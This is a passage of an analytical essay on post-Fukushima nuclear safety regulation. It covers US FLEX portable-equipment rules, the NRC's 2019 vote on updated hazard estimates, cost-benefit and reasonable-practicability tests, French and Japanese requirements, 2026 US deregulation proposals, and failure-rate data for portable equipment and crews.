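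### Deciding early that the power is not coming back

Switching off equipment sounds like a small task, but a delay can use up most of the slack. At the imaginary plant, the batteries last two hours at full load. Staff want to stretch them to five hours by switching off nonessential equipment after the first hour. Half the charge is then left, enough for one more hour at full load, and it has to last four. They must therefore cut the load to a quarter. If they do this after *t* hours, the batteries last in total:

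*t* + 4(2 − *t*) = 8 − 3*t* hours

Every minute of delay costs three minutes of battery life. The fuel overheats about two hours after the batteries run out, and the crew needs five hours to connect a generator:

| Load cut after | Batteries last | Fuel overheats after | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | None: the generator is an hour late |

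Operators have reason to wait before switching equipment off, because in most blackouts the grid or a diesel comes back fairly soon, and some of that equipment might help them restore power. But if they first had to find out why the diesels had failed, they could easily act an hour too late. Dominion put the FLEX steps into its symptom-based emergency procedures, with conditions for starting and ending them, so the crew can respond to the loss of power before they know its cause.

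### The scenario inside the plan

FLEX is planned around a particular kind of damage, whatever the cause. Dominion's plan uses no specific initiating event. It assumes that the control rods go in, that everyone on site is available, and that there is no attack or other accident at the same time. It also assumes that water tanks, fuel tanks and other permanent equipment survive if their buildings are strong enough to resist earthquakes, floods and high winds. Finally, it assumes that the pumps at the heat sink have failed but that the water and the strong pipes leading to it remain.

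The plan's most questionable assumption is that the emergency switchboards, battery chargers and batteries remain intact. The flood at Fukushima Daiichi disabled switchgear and cut off battery power, so the standard FLEX scenario is milder than the accident that led to it. The European blackout scenario was also milder than that accident.

When the NRC sent its *Draft Final Rule* (2016) to the commissioners, it included a formal disagreement from some staff members about the loss of AC and DC power together. Their concern was reasonable, since common-cause failures often affect systems that planners treat as separate.

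Two points partly justify the NRC's approach. First, engineers have to assume that some equipment still works, because if every pump, pipe and switchboard is broken, there is nothing to connect a generator to. Second, the requirement on explosions and fires covers some of the gap. Under the guidelines for large-area damage, plants have instructions for running a steam-driven pump by hand without AC or DC power. The industry has also written FLEX instructions for losing power to the instruments. But an instruction for a case is weaker protection than a whole response planned around it, with deadlines that staff have shown they can meet.

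FLEX also concentrates on preventing fuel damage. Crews could use the same pumps after fuel melts, but the guide leaves coordinating that work to the severe accident guidelines. NRC staff proposed making those guidelines compulsory in the same rule. The commissioners rejected this in 2015, although inspectors had found in 2011 that plants applied the guidelines inconsistently. Burns argued that owners had since corrected the problems and that inspectors could check a strengthened voluntary programme.

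### Where the list of hazards returns

How owners protect the equipment also depends on specific hazards. Under the guide, each owner considers earthquakes, floods, severe storms, snow and extreme cold, and high temperatures, decides which apply to the plant, and designs the equipment's storage and transport around them. The *FLEX Integrated Plan* (2013) for Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, in the Arizona desert, concluded that the plant's equipment needed protection from earthquakes and extreme heat.

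That is a sensible choice for a desert, and a building that can withstand an earthquake will also withstand many other hazards. But the owner has gone back to asking which event might happen. The crew can use a portable pump whatever caused the blackout, as long as the cause did not also destroy the pump.

Section 50.155 requires owners to have equipment "reasonably protected" from natural phenomena as large as those in the plant's design basis. This is an odd standard for equipment whose purpose is to help in larger events. The imaginary plant has a 5-metre design flood, and its diesels fail when the water reaches 6.4 metres. The owner could keep the portable equipment in either of two places:

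| Storage place | Equipment stays dry up to | Available when the diesels fail at 6.4 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground level, behind the 5-metre sea wall | about 5 m | No |
| A hill at 9 metres | 9 m | Yes |

Both places would meet the standard for floods. At ground level, the portable generators would flood before the diesels failed, so they would be useless in the emergency that Fukushima had made most obvious, though they would still help after an electrical fault or a mechanical failure. On the hill, the portable generators would help in a flood too, and the owner would not need to know whether the water would reach 6.5 metres or 8.5.

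### The vote over updated estimates

For several years the NRC had planned to set a higher standard. In March 2012 it told every plant to reassess its flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, about two-thirds of US plants found flood hazards greater than they were originally designed to withstand.

Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) explains that the staff proposed requiring owners to account for the new estimates in their FLEX plans, and to have training, drills and a single coordinated set of procedures. The commissioners backed the flooding part in March 2015, and it went into the 2016 draft of section 50.155. The industry guide already included a method for checking FLEX plans against new estimates, with one appendix for floods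 and another for earthquakes.

On 24 January 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove the requirement. Three Republicans, Chairman Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, formed the majority, and two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Burns, dissented. The final rule kept a general duty to train staff but dropped the requirements for drills, staffing and communications.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2019) gives the majority's reasons. The NRC generally has to show that a new requirement for existing plants would make the public substantially safer and would justify its cost, unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection. The majority thought that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that nothing learned since had changed this. It found no basis for concluding that rules on drills and staffing, which industry guidance already covered, would add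 a substantial benefit.

The majority argued that the NRC could handle the new flood and earthquake estimates plant by plant. Staff would continue to review each site, and the agency could change, suspend or revoke a plant's licence if necessary. According to Exchange Monitor, the majority also answered that the Commission should not use internal instructions to its staff, like the 2015 decision, to impose binding duties on owners.

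Baran called the decision a "complete U-turn" in a letter to two senators, published by the NRC (2019). He wrote that the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection, and that no public comment on the proposed rule, including from industry, had questioned the need to protect the equipment from current hazards. Changes at individual plants were supposed to be in addition to the rule. He also warned that climate change would alter flood hazards, which owners had mostly calculated decades earlier.

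In a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019), Burns compared the decision with the Fukushima accident, which he said happened because the operator and regulator failed to act on new knowledge of natural hazards, especially floods.

The dissenters had the better argument. When the NRC reviews each plant individually, it must justify every change separately, and the owner can dispute each one. A general duty to protect backup equipment against current hazard estimates would make it harder for an owner to delay action while waiting for further study, as TEPCO did. The majority was right that removing the requirement did not stop the NRC from acting at a particular plant, and an inland site whose new flood estimate had barely changed might gain nothing from another analysis.

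The Task Force's recommendation gives the majority only limited support. The Task Force proposed protecting portable equipment against design-basis hazards, which is close to what the final rule requires. But it also wanted owners to update the design basis where the new estimates warranted it, and the NRC did not generally require that.

The disputed requirement would have addressed underestimated hazards, since every owner had already listed floods and earthquakes. A better flood estimate doesn't directly protect against an unidentified hazard. Moving a generator to higher ground or into a stronger building might happen to help, because it would separate the generator further from the equipment it was meant to replace.

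### When the event destroys the equipment

The general objection to FLEX is that an event severe enough to disable the plant's permanent systems may also disable the portable ones. Spare sets alone don't solve this problem. In slides for an NRC briefing, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2014) discussed a plan by another plant owner, Entergy, which included several spare sets but only one machine for clearing debris. NRC reviewers had noted that the machine might not free the spares in time. The group also pointed out that nobody was required to monitor the heaters in storage sheds, although cold weather had previously disabled better-maintained safety equipment.

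The debris machine is a potential source of common-cause failure, because every set depends on it. Storage can create the same problem less visibly. Suppose a severe storm has a 10 percent chance of destroying each of two sheds, each holding one set. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both sets is 1 percent. If the sheds are so close together that a storm destroying one has a 50 percent chance of destroying the other, the chance rises to 5 percent. If both sets are in one equally weak shed, the chance is 10 percent, and the second set protects only against a breakdown of the first.

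Defenders of FLEX reasonably reply that the portable equipment differs from the permanent equipment in important ways. It is normally disconnected, so an electrical fault in the plant can't reach it. Staff can move it if they have warning of a flood, and they can connect it at more than one point. Owners can store the sets far apart. The response centres are about 2,000 kilometres from each other, so hardly any natural event could damage both of them and the plant.

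How well FLEX equipment would survive an unidentified hazard depends on how the plant's owner stores it. Dominion's plan for North Anna uses a storage building that protects against the hazards identified for the site. A single building can be much stronger than scattered sheds, but an event that exceeds its design could destroy everything inside. Storing equipment in separate places is usually better against an unidentified hazard, because nobody can know how strong a building would need to be to withstand it.

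Equipment brought in from outside is the best protection against losing everything at the site, but a reactor with no working cooling could overheat long before a delivery arrives from the response centres in Memphis or Phoenix. The centres can help only if the installed equipment, or whatever portable equipment survives, keeps the fuel cool for about the first day.

At Fukushima Daiichi, Units 2 and 3 kept some cooling for more than a day, so equipment arriving after 24 hours might have saved them if crews could have connected it and lowered the reactors' pressure. Unit 1 could have been helped in time only by equipment that was already on site, had not been flooded and could work without the plant's batteries. The hydrogen explosions also wrecked hoses and a power cable, so if a plan had failed at one reactor, an explosion there could have made it harder to use portable equipment at the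 others.

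## How much protection to require when the hazard has no known frequency

A regulator that wants protection against unidentified hazards must decide how much to make plant owners spend on it. For an identified hazard, it can compare the cost of a measure with the harm the measure would probably prevent. That comparison requires the frequency of the accident, which nobody knows for an unidentified hazard.

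### Where cost-benefit analysis stalls

Suppose that a measure costs $50 million and halves the chance of a $100 billion accident at a reactor with 20 years left to run. These figures are illustrative and undiscounted, so a dollar saved in 20 years counts as much as a dollar spent today. If the accident would otherwise happen with frequency *f* per reactor-year, the expected saving is:

½ × *f* × 20 × $100 billion = *f* × $1 trillion

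The measure pays for itself if the saving is at least $50 million, so *f* must be at least 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or once in 20,000 reactor-years.

| Accident frequency, per reactor-year | Expected saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $200 million | Yes |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | No |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | No |

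Discounting makes the test harder to pass. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) for its beyond-design-basis rule uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent a year. The break-even frequency would rise to about 7 in 100,000 at the lower rate and 9 in 100,000 at the higher.

Analysts can debate the value of *f* for a listed event, but the historical record doesn't give them a value for unlisted ones. Even for core-melt accidents from all causes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 reactor-years, a range that includes the break-even frequency. If analysts subtracted the calculated frequency of listed accidents from this total, the remainder could be almost zero or almost the entire total.

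The other numbers are uncertain too. A portable generator might prevent all the harm from an unforeseen event, or the event might destroy the generator, so nobody can say how much the generator would reduce the risk.

Measures that protect a safety function have an advantage because they also help against listed hazards. Suppose listed events alone would cause the accident 3 times in 100,000 reactor-years. Unlisted events then need to add only 2 in 100,000 for the measure to break even. Regulators can't calculate whether unlisted events add that much, but they can judge whether 2 in 100,000 is plausible more easily than they can estimate a frequency with no starting point.

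### Adequate protection and the price of FLEX

US law lets the NRC avoid this calculation for adequate protection, which it must require whatever the cost. Congress did not define "adequate protection" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. As Nourbakhsh explains in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, the Act also lets the agency order further improvements, for which it may consider cost. In 1987 a federal appeals court called this power "entirely discretionary".

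In March 2012 the NRC's commissioners decided that FLEX, the programme of portable pumps and generators, was necessary for adequate protection. Fukushima had shown that an extreme natural event could threaten the layers of protection that prevent or limit an accident, as well as the emergency plans for people nearby. Because of that decision, NRC staff did not have to estimate how often such an event would happen or show that the benefits of FLEX exceeded its cost.

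On the same day, the NRC ordered better water-level gauges for spent fuel pools. The commissioners claimed only that the gauges would give greater assurance of safety, and they exempted the order from the usual cost test.

The NRC later estimated that FLEX, the gauges and related industry work cost $1.9 billion in present value at a 7 percent discount rate, or $2.3 billion at 3 percent. The average site paid about $29 million upfront and about $170,000 a year afterwards, or roughly $32 million over 20 years without discounting. If the programme halved the chance of a $100 billion accident at a site, it would break even at an accident frequency of about 3 in 100,000 a year.

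The commissioners' 2019 vote on updated flood and earthquake estimates involved much less money. In 2016 the staff expected the draft rule, including the duty to account for those estimates, to cost another $141 million at a 7 percent discount rate. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Addenda* (2018) put the cost of the reduced rule at $7.2 million, mostly for owners to check that they already complied. The commissioners therefore saved about $134 million, or 7 percent of what the industry had already spent. The staff had warned in the 2016 analysis, however, that the cost could be substantially higher if plants needed more than a reasonable level of protection.

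Neither analysis puts a dollar value on the accidents that the rule might prevent. The 2018 document describes the benefits in words, including confidence that equipment would be available after severe floods and earthquakes. That claim had some support, because owners still had to protect the equipment against the plant's original design hazards. But the commissioners had just removed the provision that would have supported it most at sites where new hazard estimates were higher.

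Adequate protection doesn't require a frequency because it leaves the decision to the commissioners' judgement. That is a reasonable way to act quickly after a disaster, but the outcome depends heavily on who holds office. Nourbakhsh, a technical adviser in the office of the NRC's safety committee, suggested a more systematic approach in which regulators would rely on calculated risk when the uncertainties and potential harm were small, and on defence in depth when both were large. This approach gives a good reason to protect against unlisted events, but regulators would still have to decide when to stop adding layers of protection.

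### The decision not to require filters

The NRC treated filtered vents very differently. If pressure in a containment rises too far during an accident, operators can release gas through a vent to keep the containment from breaking. A filter on the vent traps most of the radioactive particles. Sweden, France and several other European countries had fitted filters long before 2011. The US debate concerned 31 boiling-water reactors with relatively small containments, similar to those at Fukushima Daiichi.

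In November 2012, NRC staff recommended requiring filters, which they expected to cost about $15 million per reactor. Their calculations alone did not justify the expense, but the staff favoured filters because the calculations were so uncertain and a filter would add a layer of defence after the fuel had melted.

The commissioners declined to require filters in March 2013. They instead required vents that would still work after severe fuel damage and told the staff to study filtering further, then ended that work in August 2015, still without requiring filters. By then the staff had calculated that the cancer risk to people nearby was already so far below the NRC's safety goals that even a perfect filter could not reduce it enough to count as a substantial improvement. Owners were also preparing to pump water into a damaged reactor or its containment, where the water would capture some of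 the radioactive material.

The water strategy was a good argument against buying filters because it used equipment that owners mostly already had. The risk calculation was less convincing for unlisted accidents because analysts had built it from accident sequences they knew about. A filter can work even if nobody knows why the fuel melted, but not if the accident breaks the containment or lets gas escape by another route.

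The main difference between FLEX, which the NRC required, and filters, which it didn't, was that FLEX never had to pass the cost test. If it had, the staff would have needed the same kind of uncertain accident frequencies that counted against filters. Price doesn't explain the decision. Filters would have cost about $15 million per reactor, or $30 million at the many sites with two reactors, while FLEX cost $29 million for an average site.

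### Reasonable practicability in Europe

The EU chose a more flexible requirement. Its amended nuclear safety directive of July 2014 set an objective for new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early or large radioactive releases. An early release leaves too little time to protect people outside the plant, and a large one requires protective measures that can't be limited to a particular area or period. Owners of older plants must make "reasonably practicable safety improvements" in good time, using the same objective as a reference.

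The directive gives no formula for deciding what is reasonably practicable. British law has the most developed answer, which dates from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. An owner must take a precaution unless its cost, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In court, the owner has to show that a precaution it did not take was not reasonably practicable.

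A precaution can therefore cost more than its expected benefit and still be compulsory. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B plant in the 1980s, British safety officials suggested that the cost could be about twice the benefit for low risks to the public and up to ten times for high ones. For the $50 million measure, a factor of two lowers the break-even frequency from 5 to 2.5 in 100,000, and a factor of ten lowers it to 0.5 in 100,000. The test is more cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but applying it numerically still requires a frequency.

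British regulators start with accepted good practice. For natural hazards, they expect a plant to withstand an event severe enough to occur only once in 10,000 years, estimated conservatively. An owner whose plant falls short usually can't avoid improving it by calculating that the improvement costs too much. Where the risk is uncertain, the regulators expect the owner to err on the side of caution.

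EDF Energy faced such a decision at Dungeness B, on the coast of Kent. After Fukushima, new modelling suggested that the shingle bank protecting the plant from the sea was weaker than engineers had believed. In 2013 the company kept the plant shut for about two months while it improved the flood defences.

Invented figures show how much the decision depended on the uncertain risk. A reactor producing 500 megawatts for 60 days at £50 per megawatt-hour would earn about £36 million. Suppose a flood severe enough to cause a £50 billion accident happens once in 1,000 years. The chance of one in those 60 days would be about 1 in 6,000, and the expected loss about £8.3 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour running the reactor, but with a disproportion factor of ten, the owner would have to accept a cost of up to £83 million to avoid the risk, so the reactor should shut down. If the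 flood came only once in 10,000 years, that limit would fall to about £8.3 million and the reactor could keep running.

When engineers can't tell which frequency is right, the cautious choice is to shut down until the wall is ready. The company could make that decision because it had a specific flood to study and a benchmark for its defences, neither of which exists for an unidentified hazard.

To prepare for a wider range of emergencies, EDF Energy bought portable pumps, generators and other equipment and stored them away from its plants, as part of a post-Fukushima programme costing about £200 million. Good practice can support such a purchase even when the accident frequency is unknown, because once many plant owners abroad have similar equipment, it is hard for one owner to claim that buying it is unreasonable. But because this argument depends on others having acted first, it gives little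 guidance on a safeguard that no one has tried.

The reasonable-practicability test also requires less of plants that are about to close. If the reactor in the first example had only two years left, the $50 million measure would need an accident frequency ten times as high to break even. This makes economic sense, but it can leave the oldest designs with the weakest case for improvement. It also gives their owners an incentive to delay work until too little time remains to justify it, so the directive's requirement for timely action is important.

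### France's hardened core

France set stricter and more specific requirements for the hardened core that its regulator, ASN, ordered EDF in 2012 to build. The hardened core is meant to prevent fuel from melting or limit the damage if it does, avoid massive radioactive releases, and let staff manage the emergency.

ASN set the hazard levels in January 2014. The equipment must withstand an earthquake 50 percent stronger than the one the plant's safety equipment already had to be designed for, or the shaking expected at the site once in 20,000 years, whichever is stronger. EDF must also consider extreme floods, storms and tornadoes.

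Adding 50 percent lets a regulator require more protection without knowing how often the larger earthquake happens. If the original design allowed for a peak acceleration of 0.2 *g* (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity), the hardened core would have to withstand at least 0.3 *g*. The margin is somewhat arbitrary, but every owner can design to it and an inspector can check the result.

Besides the extra diesel generator for each reactor, the core includes an additional water source and a protected emergency centre. EDF had until the end of 2018 to install the generators, but ASN extended the deadline to the end of 2020 after construction delays. The generators are now in service. EDF is installing other parts during the reactors' fourth ten-yearly safety reviews, and that work will continue into the 2030s, about twenty years after ASN's order.

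EDF initially estimated that its post-Fukushima programme would cost about €10 billion, though it had already planned about half of that spending. The total is about €170 million for each of the 58 reactors it then operated. The programme covers much more than FLEX does, so the costs are not directly comparable, but they show how much more expensive it is to install permanent equipment for extreme hazards.

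EDF also created a mobile response force of about 300 staff, the Force d'action rapide nucléaire. Teams from four regional bases can bring pumps, generators and fuel to any French nuclear plant. They are supposed to start work there within 12 hours of an alert and have their equipment fully running within 24. They can help every reactor on a site at the same time, which addresses a weakness in TEPCO's planning before the Fukushima accident.

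### Japan's protected emergency facilities

Japan's post-Fukushima standards, which took effect in July 2013, require each reactor to have a separate facility for use after a deliberate aircraft crash or another attack. The facility contains an emergency control room, power supplies and pumps that can cool the reactor and containment. Owners generally have to put it at least 100 metres from the reactor building or make it strong enough to survive the same crash. It must have enough supplies to operate for seven days without outside help, and it must withstand earthquakes and tsunamis somewhat beyond the plant's design levels.

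The first deadline was July 2018. In 2015 the Nuclear Regulation Authority changed it to five years after the approval of each reactor's main construction plan, because its reviews were taking so long. Owners asked for another extension in 2019, and the authority refused. Kyushu Electric had to shut Unit 1 at its Sendai plant in March 2020 and could not restart it until November, after finishing the facility. The company had estimated the cost for Sendai's two reactors at more than 200 billion yen (nearly $2 billion at the time), about as much as the whole US industry spent on FLEX and related measures.

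The twelve pressurised-water reactors that restarted after the accident now have these facilities. Work at boiling-water reactors is further behind. TEPCO missed the October 2025 deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 7 and did not expect to finish until August 2029. The industry has pressed for more time, arguing that the projects are unusually complex and that labour is short.

The authority's decision to shut a working reactor over a missed deadline is the clearest contrast with the older Japanese practice of letting owners postpone safety work. The second control room and separate pumps were expensive protection against a rather specific scenario, and the money was not available for other improvements. But they could also help after a fire or an electrical failure, as long as staff could reach them.

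### What fixed and portable equipment assume

No form of protection is free of assumptions about the unknown event:

| Protection | What the event must leave intact or allow |
|---|---|
| Portable equipment on site | Hours for a crew to work, a usable route and somewhere to connect |
| French hardened core | Conditions within the core's design levels, and working connections to the reactor |
| Japanese emergency facility | Either the main plant or the separate building, with usable pipes and cables between them |
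| Mobile response force or outside depot | Enough cooling for the first 12 to 24 hours, and a way into the site |

Fixed equipment starts much faster than equipment brought in by truck. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, a protected diesel generator with its own surviving switchboard would have been far more useful than a truck that arrived after fuel damage had begun.

Engineers must choose the location and strength of fixed equipment in advance, which they can do only by imagining particular hazards. If a flood rises above the level they planned for, or a fault spreads through a shared cable, an expensive fixed backup may fail along with the systems it backs up. A portable pump is easier to redirect because its crew can use another water source or connection if the usual one is unavailable.

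France's combination of fixed and portable equipment suits an unidentified hazard better than either kind alone. The hardened core provides cooling in the hours before help arrives, and the response force can deal with damage that the designers did not expect. A single event could still disable both, because the crews need a surviving connection to the reactor. A regulator with limited money should therefore look for the assumptions that fixed and portable equipment share. Adding a second water connection on another side of the building may improve safety more than buying another pump.

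### Proposed changes to US requirements for existing plants

France and Japan are still completing work ordered after Fukushima, while the NRC is reconsidering how it imposes requirements. President Trump's May 2025 executive order requires it to finish revising its regulations by 23 November 2026.

One package, which Hale (2026) describes in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, came out in September and would update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities. Chairman Ho Nieh argues that it maintains strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints and reflecting operating experience. Predictable rules do have value, since an owner may hesitate to invest in a plant if the regulator can keep changing its requirements.

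If the NRC needed stronger evidence of benefit before ordering an improvement, it would find it harder to require general-purpose protection against unlisted hazards, because nobody can say how often those hazards would cause an accident. The NRC could still use the adequate-protection route to bypass the cost test, but commissioners would have to be willing to do so before an accident as well as after one.

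The licensing package that the NRC announced in July has a related provision for plants under construction. The agency can currently order changes to an approved reactor design to make plants more alike, among other reasons. The proposal would remove that reason, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). This seems a modest loss for safety, because the NRC could still order changes for other reasons.

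A less noticed part of the July package could matter more. Owners can make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC first, provided the changes don't increase accident risk more than minimally. The proposal would let them use probabilistic risk assessment to show this. If an owner wanted to remove a backup pump that would be useful mainly in unforeseen accidents, the calculated increase in risk would be close to zero, because the assessment's event trees don't include those accidents.

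The NRC's partial answer is that owners would also have to consider defence in depth and safety margins. Whether that protects the pump depends on how seriously inspectors take them when the calculated risk barely changes. NRC officials said the July package could save the agency and industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That estimate helps in judging the cost of the old rules, but it can't include the value of protection against accidents nobody has identified.

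The September package is well behind schedule. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), issued in February, scheduled the proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November. The final rule does not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

### Removing "as low as reasonably achievable"

In July 2026 the NRC also proposed dropping the 50-year-old "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle from its radiation rules. The principle requires plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limits.

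ALARA resembles reasonable practicability because it requires improvement without setting an end point. It mostly concerns radiation exposure during routine work, and removing it would leave FLEX in place. The dispute over ALARA matters for unlisted hazards because it is about whether a regulator should enforce an open-ended duty when it could set a numerical limit instead.

The principle is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that added cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. A commonly used estimate is a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If 1,000 workers each received 10 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert), the model would predict about 0.5 extra cancer deaths. Halving their doses would prevent about 0.25 deaths, even if everyone was already well below the US worker limit of 50 millisieverts a year.

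The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a graded system in which users take more precautions as doses approach the limits. It argues that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Nieh told reporters that designers of new reactors were trying to "hit a moving target" when deciding how much shielding to install. He expected little change at facilities with established radiation programmes.

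Critics of the change object to weakening protections based on the linear model. The limits would stay the same, but McDermott (2026) noted in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that doses could gradually rise toward them without ALARA. The NRC replied that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects and that remaining standards and industry practice would help control exposure.

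Nieh has a fair point about uncertainty for designers, and a clearer rule could be easier to enforce. But the NRC's position is somewhat awkward, because it would keep dose limits based on the linear model and drop the duty that follows most directly from that model. If small doses carry some risk, reducing them is worthwhile when it can be done cheaply, even below the threshold for extra precautions.

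The case for a numerical threshold is still much stronger for routine radiation than for unidentified accidents, because a plant can measure its workers' doses and see whether they are rising. Replacing an open-ended duty with a threshold would be riskier for hazards that nobody has identified, since the plant can't measure its exposure to them.

The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA, McDermott reported. Comments on the NRC's proposal were due by 31 August, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Nieh defended the proposal again in September in POWER's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), saying it would replace vague expectations with clear dose thresholds. This rule does not appear to be final either.

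### Ending the aircraft-impact rule

Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crashing into the plant. They must show that, with little operator action, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would stay protected. The NRC adopted the rule as an improvement beyond adequate protection, so it can repeal the rule without changing its view of what adequate protection requires.

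In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed giving certain regulations a conditional expiry date, in response to a separate executive order on reducing regulation. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reported that the aircraft rule was among several requirements the agency considered obsolete. The main rule on expiry dates took effect on 8 January 2026. The NRC then listed the aircraft rule separately in its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a schedule updated in March, with a final rule planned for 1 April. The planned date does not establish that the NRC issued the rule.

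The NRC argues more broadly that outdated requirements make reactors slower and more expensive to build. The aircraft rule has affected designs, and Westinghouse, for example, had to strengthen the building around its AP1000 reactor partly to meet it. A small reactor with much less radioactive material may also need less protection than the large plants for which the NRC wrote the rule.

The argument for keeping the assessment is that it makes designers consider damage across a large part of the plant while they can still move walls, pumps and cables cheaply. Separating two cooling systems because an aircraft might hit one can also keep a fire or an unforeseen explosion from destroying both. Section 50.155 would still require plans for explosions and fires, but those plans rely heavily on crews working after the damage, while the aircraft rule is more likely to produce protection that is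 already in place.

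## How coping measures have performed in tests and real emergencies

Plant owners have spent billions of dollars on portable pumps, protected buildings and off-site depots without knowing how often they will need them. But they can test whether the equipment starts and whether crews can connect it in time, and they can study plants that lost their normal power or cooling.

Some of this evidence says much more than the rest about unidentified hazards. The table runs from the most useful kind to the least:

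| Evidence | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event at full power, in which crews use the safeguard to keep the fuel cool | How often the same thing would work again |
| Real emergency in which crews had to restore cooling | Whether they would manage with less time or worse damage |
| Real emergency in which installed equipment was enough | The portable equipment |
| Unannounced drill | Real damage, danger and exhaustion |
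| Planned drill or routine test | The decision to start, as well as everything a drill leaves out |
| Expert estimate or risk calculation | Whatever the experts assumed |

Most of what engineers know about FLEX comes from routine tests and expert estimates. The few real emergencies have provided more evidence about installed equipment and improvisation than about FLEX.

### How often portable equipment fails

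Degonish (2022), in *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis*, pooled records from 99 US plants, running from each site's adoption of FLEX to roughly 2019. The last column here combines his failure rates to give the chance that a machine starts and then runs for 24 hours, the period that NRC risk models normally use:

| Equipment | Failures to start | Failures while running | Chance of completing 24 hours |
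|---|---|---|---|
| Portable diesel generators (180) | 67 in 1,549 attempts | 9 in 937 hours | about 75% |
| Portable diesel-driven pumps (256) | 75 in 2,236 attempts | 16 in 1,065 hours | about 67% |

These odds are poor for a single machine, so the rule requiring a spare set seems sensible. If failures are independent, a generator and its spare would both fail about 6 percent of the time, and a pump and its spare about 11 percent. A shared cause, such as bad fuel, would raise those figures, while a quick repair would lower them.

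The 24-hour figures are extrapolated from much shorter test runs, which averaged about 36 minutes for a generator and less than half an hour for a pump. The table may be too pessimistic, because engines that get through their first few minutes may go on running well. But some faults, such as slow overheating or a clogged fuel filter, might appear only after hours of work, and half-hour tests would miss them.

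Degonish acknowledges that the records also have weaknesses. Analysts estimated many of the test counts from maintenance schedules. Some failures were probably early problems with new equipment, and the failure counts include battery faults that staff could have fixed within 15 minutes. Results also varied widely between sites. Generators started on all 104 attempts at one site and failed on both attempts at another.

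Installed equipment has been more reliable than portable equipment. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2021) cites a review of plant owners' preliminary data by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In that review, portable diesel generators failed to start 3 to 10 times as often as installed emergency diesels, and failed while running 2 to 5 times as often. Portable pumps failed to start at least 8 times as often as installed pumps, and failed while running at least 6 times as often.

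Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of weakly informed priors for flex data* (2020) called the owners' draft failure estimates "untenable" for use in risk assessments, partly because of two calculation errors. Degonish's 2022 figures use other statistical methods. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but a machine that is kept in a shed and run for half an hour every few months is probably less reliable than an installed diesel maintained under much stricter rules.

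### How often crews make mistakes

A working generator is no use if the crew can't connect it. Few crews have ever deployed FLEX equipment in an emergency, so the NRC asked a panel of six experts, three from its own staff and three from industry, to estimate how often people would fail. Xing, Kichline and colleagues (2020), in *Applying HRA to FLEX*, describe how the panel worked through two scenarios in five teleconferences and a workshop. ("HRA" stands for human reliability analysis.) These are its central estimates:

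| Task | Chance of failure after a flood | Chance of failure with no external hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a portable generator to the plant | 14% | 6% |
| Connect it | 16% | 9% |
| Operate it | 12% | 5% |
| Declare that the power will be out for a long time | 19% | 31% |

If the tasks are independent, a crew in the flood has about a 36 percent chance of failing to get power from the generator. Adding the chance that nobody makes the declaration in time raises the figure to almost 50 percent. The panel's figures for a portable pump were similar.

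The last row matters most for an unidentified hazard. Once the declaration is made, the crew switches off nonessential equipment and brings out the portable sets. In this scenario the batteries last four hours, and the crew has one hour to make the declaration. After a flood, the shift manager can look outside and see that the grid is unlikely to come back soon. But an unforeseen fault could easily cut power on a sunny day, when the manager is more likely to hope for a quick repair.

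The panel's estimates for connecting a generator in the flood ranged from 4 to 41 percent. The panel deliberately chose difficult conditions, and its estimates date from about 2018, when FLEX training was infrequent and often not hands-on. But it also assumed that crews had enough time for every task, which they might not have in a real emergency.

A second NRC project produced very different numbers. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Cooper and Franklin, 2020), the second volume of the same work, reports estimates from analysts who visited two plants in 2019 and used a new method. For a large earthquake at a plant with a firm one-hour rule, four of the five analysts who gave full results put the chance of failing to declare at 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The fifth put it at 14 percent because operators might keep trying other ways to restore power.

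Clear rules and better training probably explain part of the difference from the panel's 19 percent. But three of the four low estimates are identical because those analysts judged that nothing in the situation would make the decision harder, so their 0.11 percent is the sum of two default values built into the method. The fifth analyst's reasoning seems closer to how people behave while waiting for power to return.

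### What risk assessments assume

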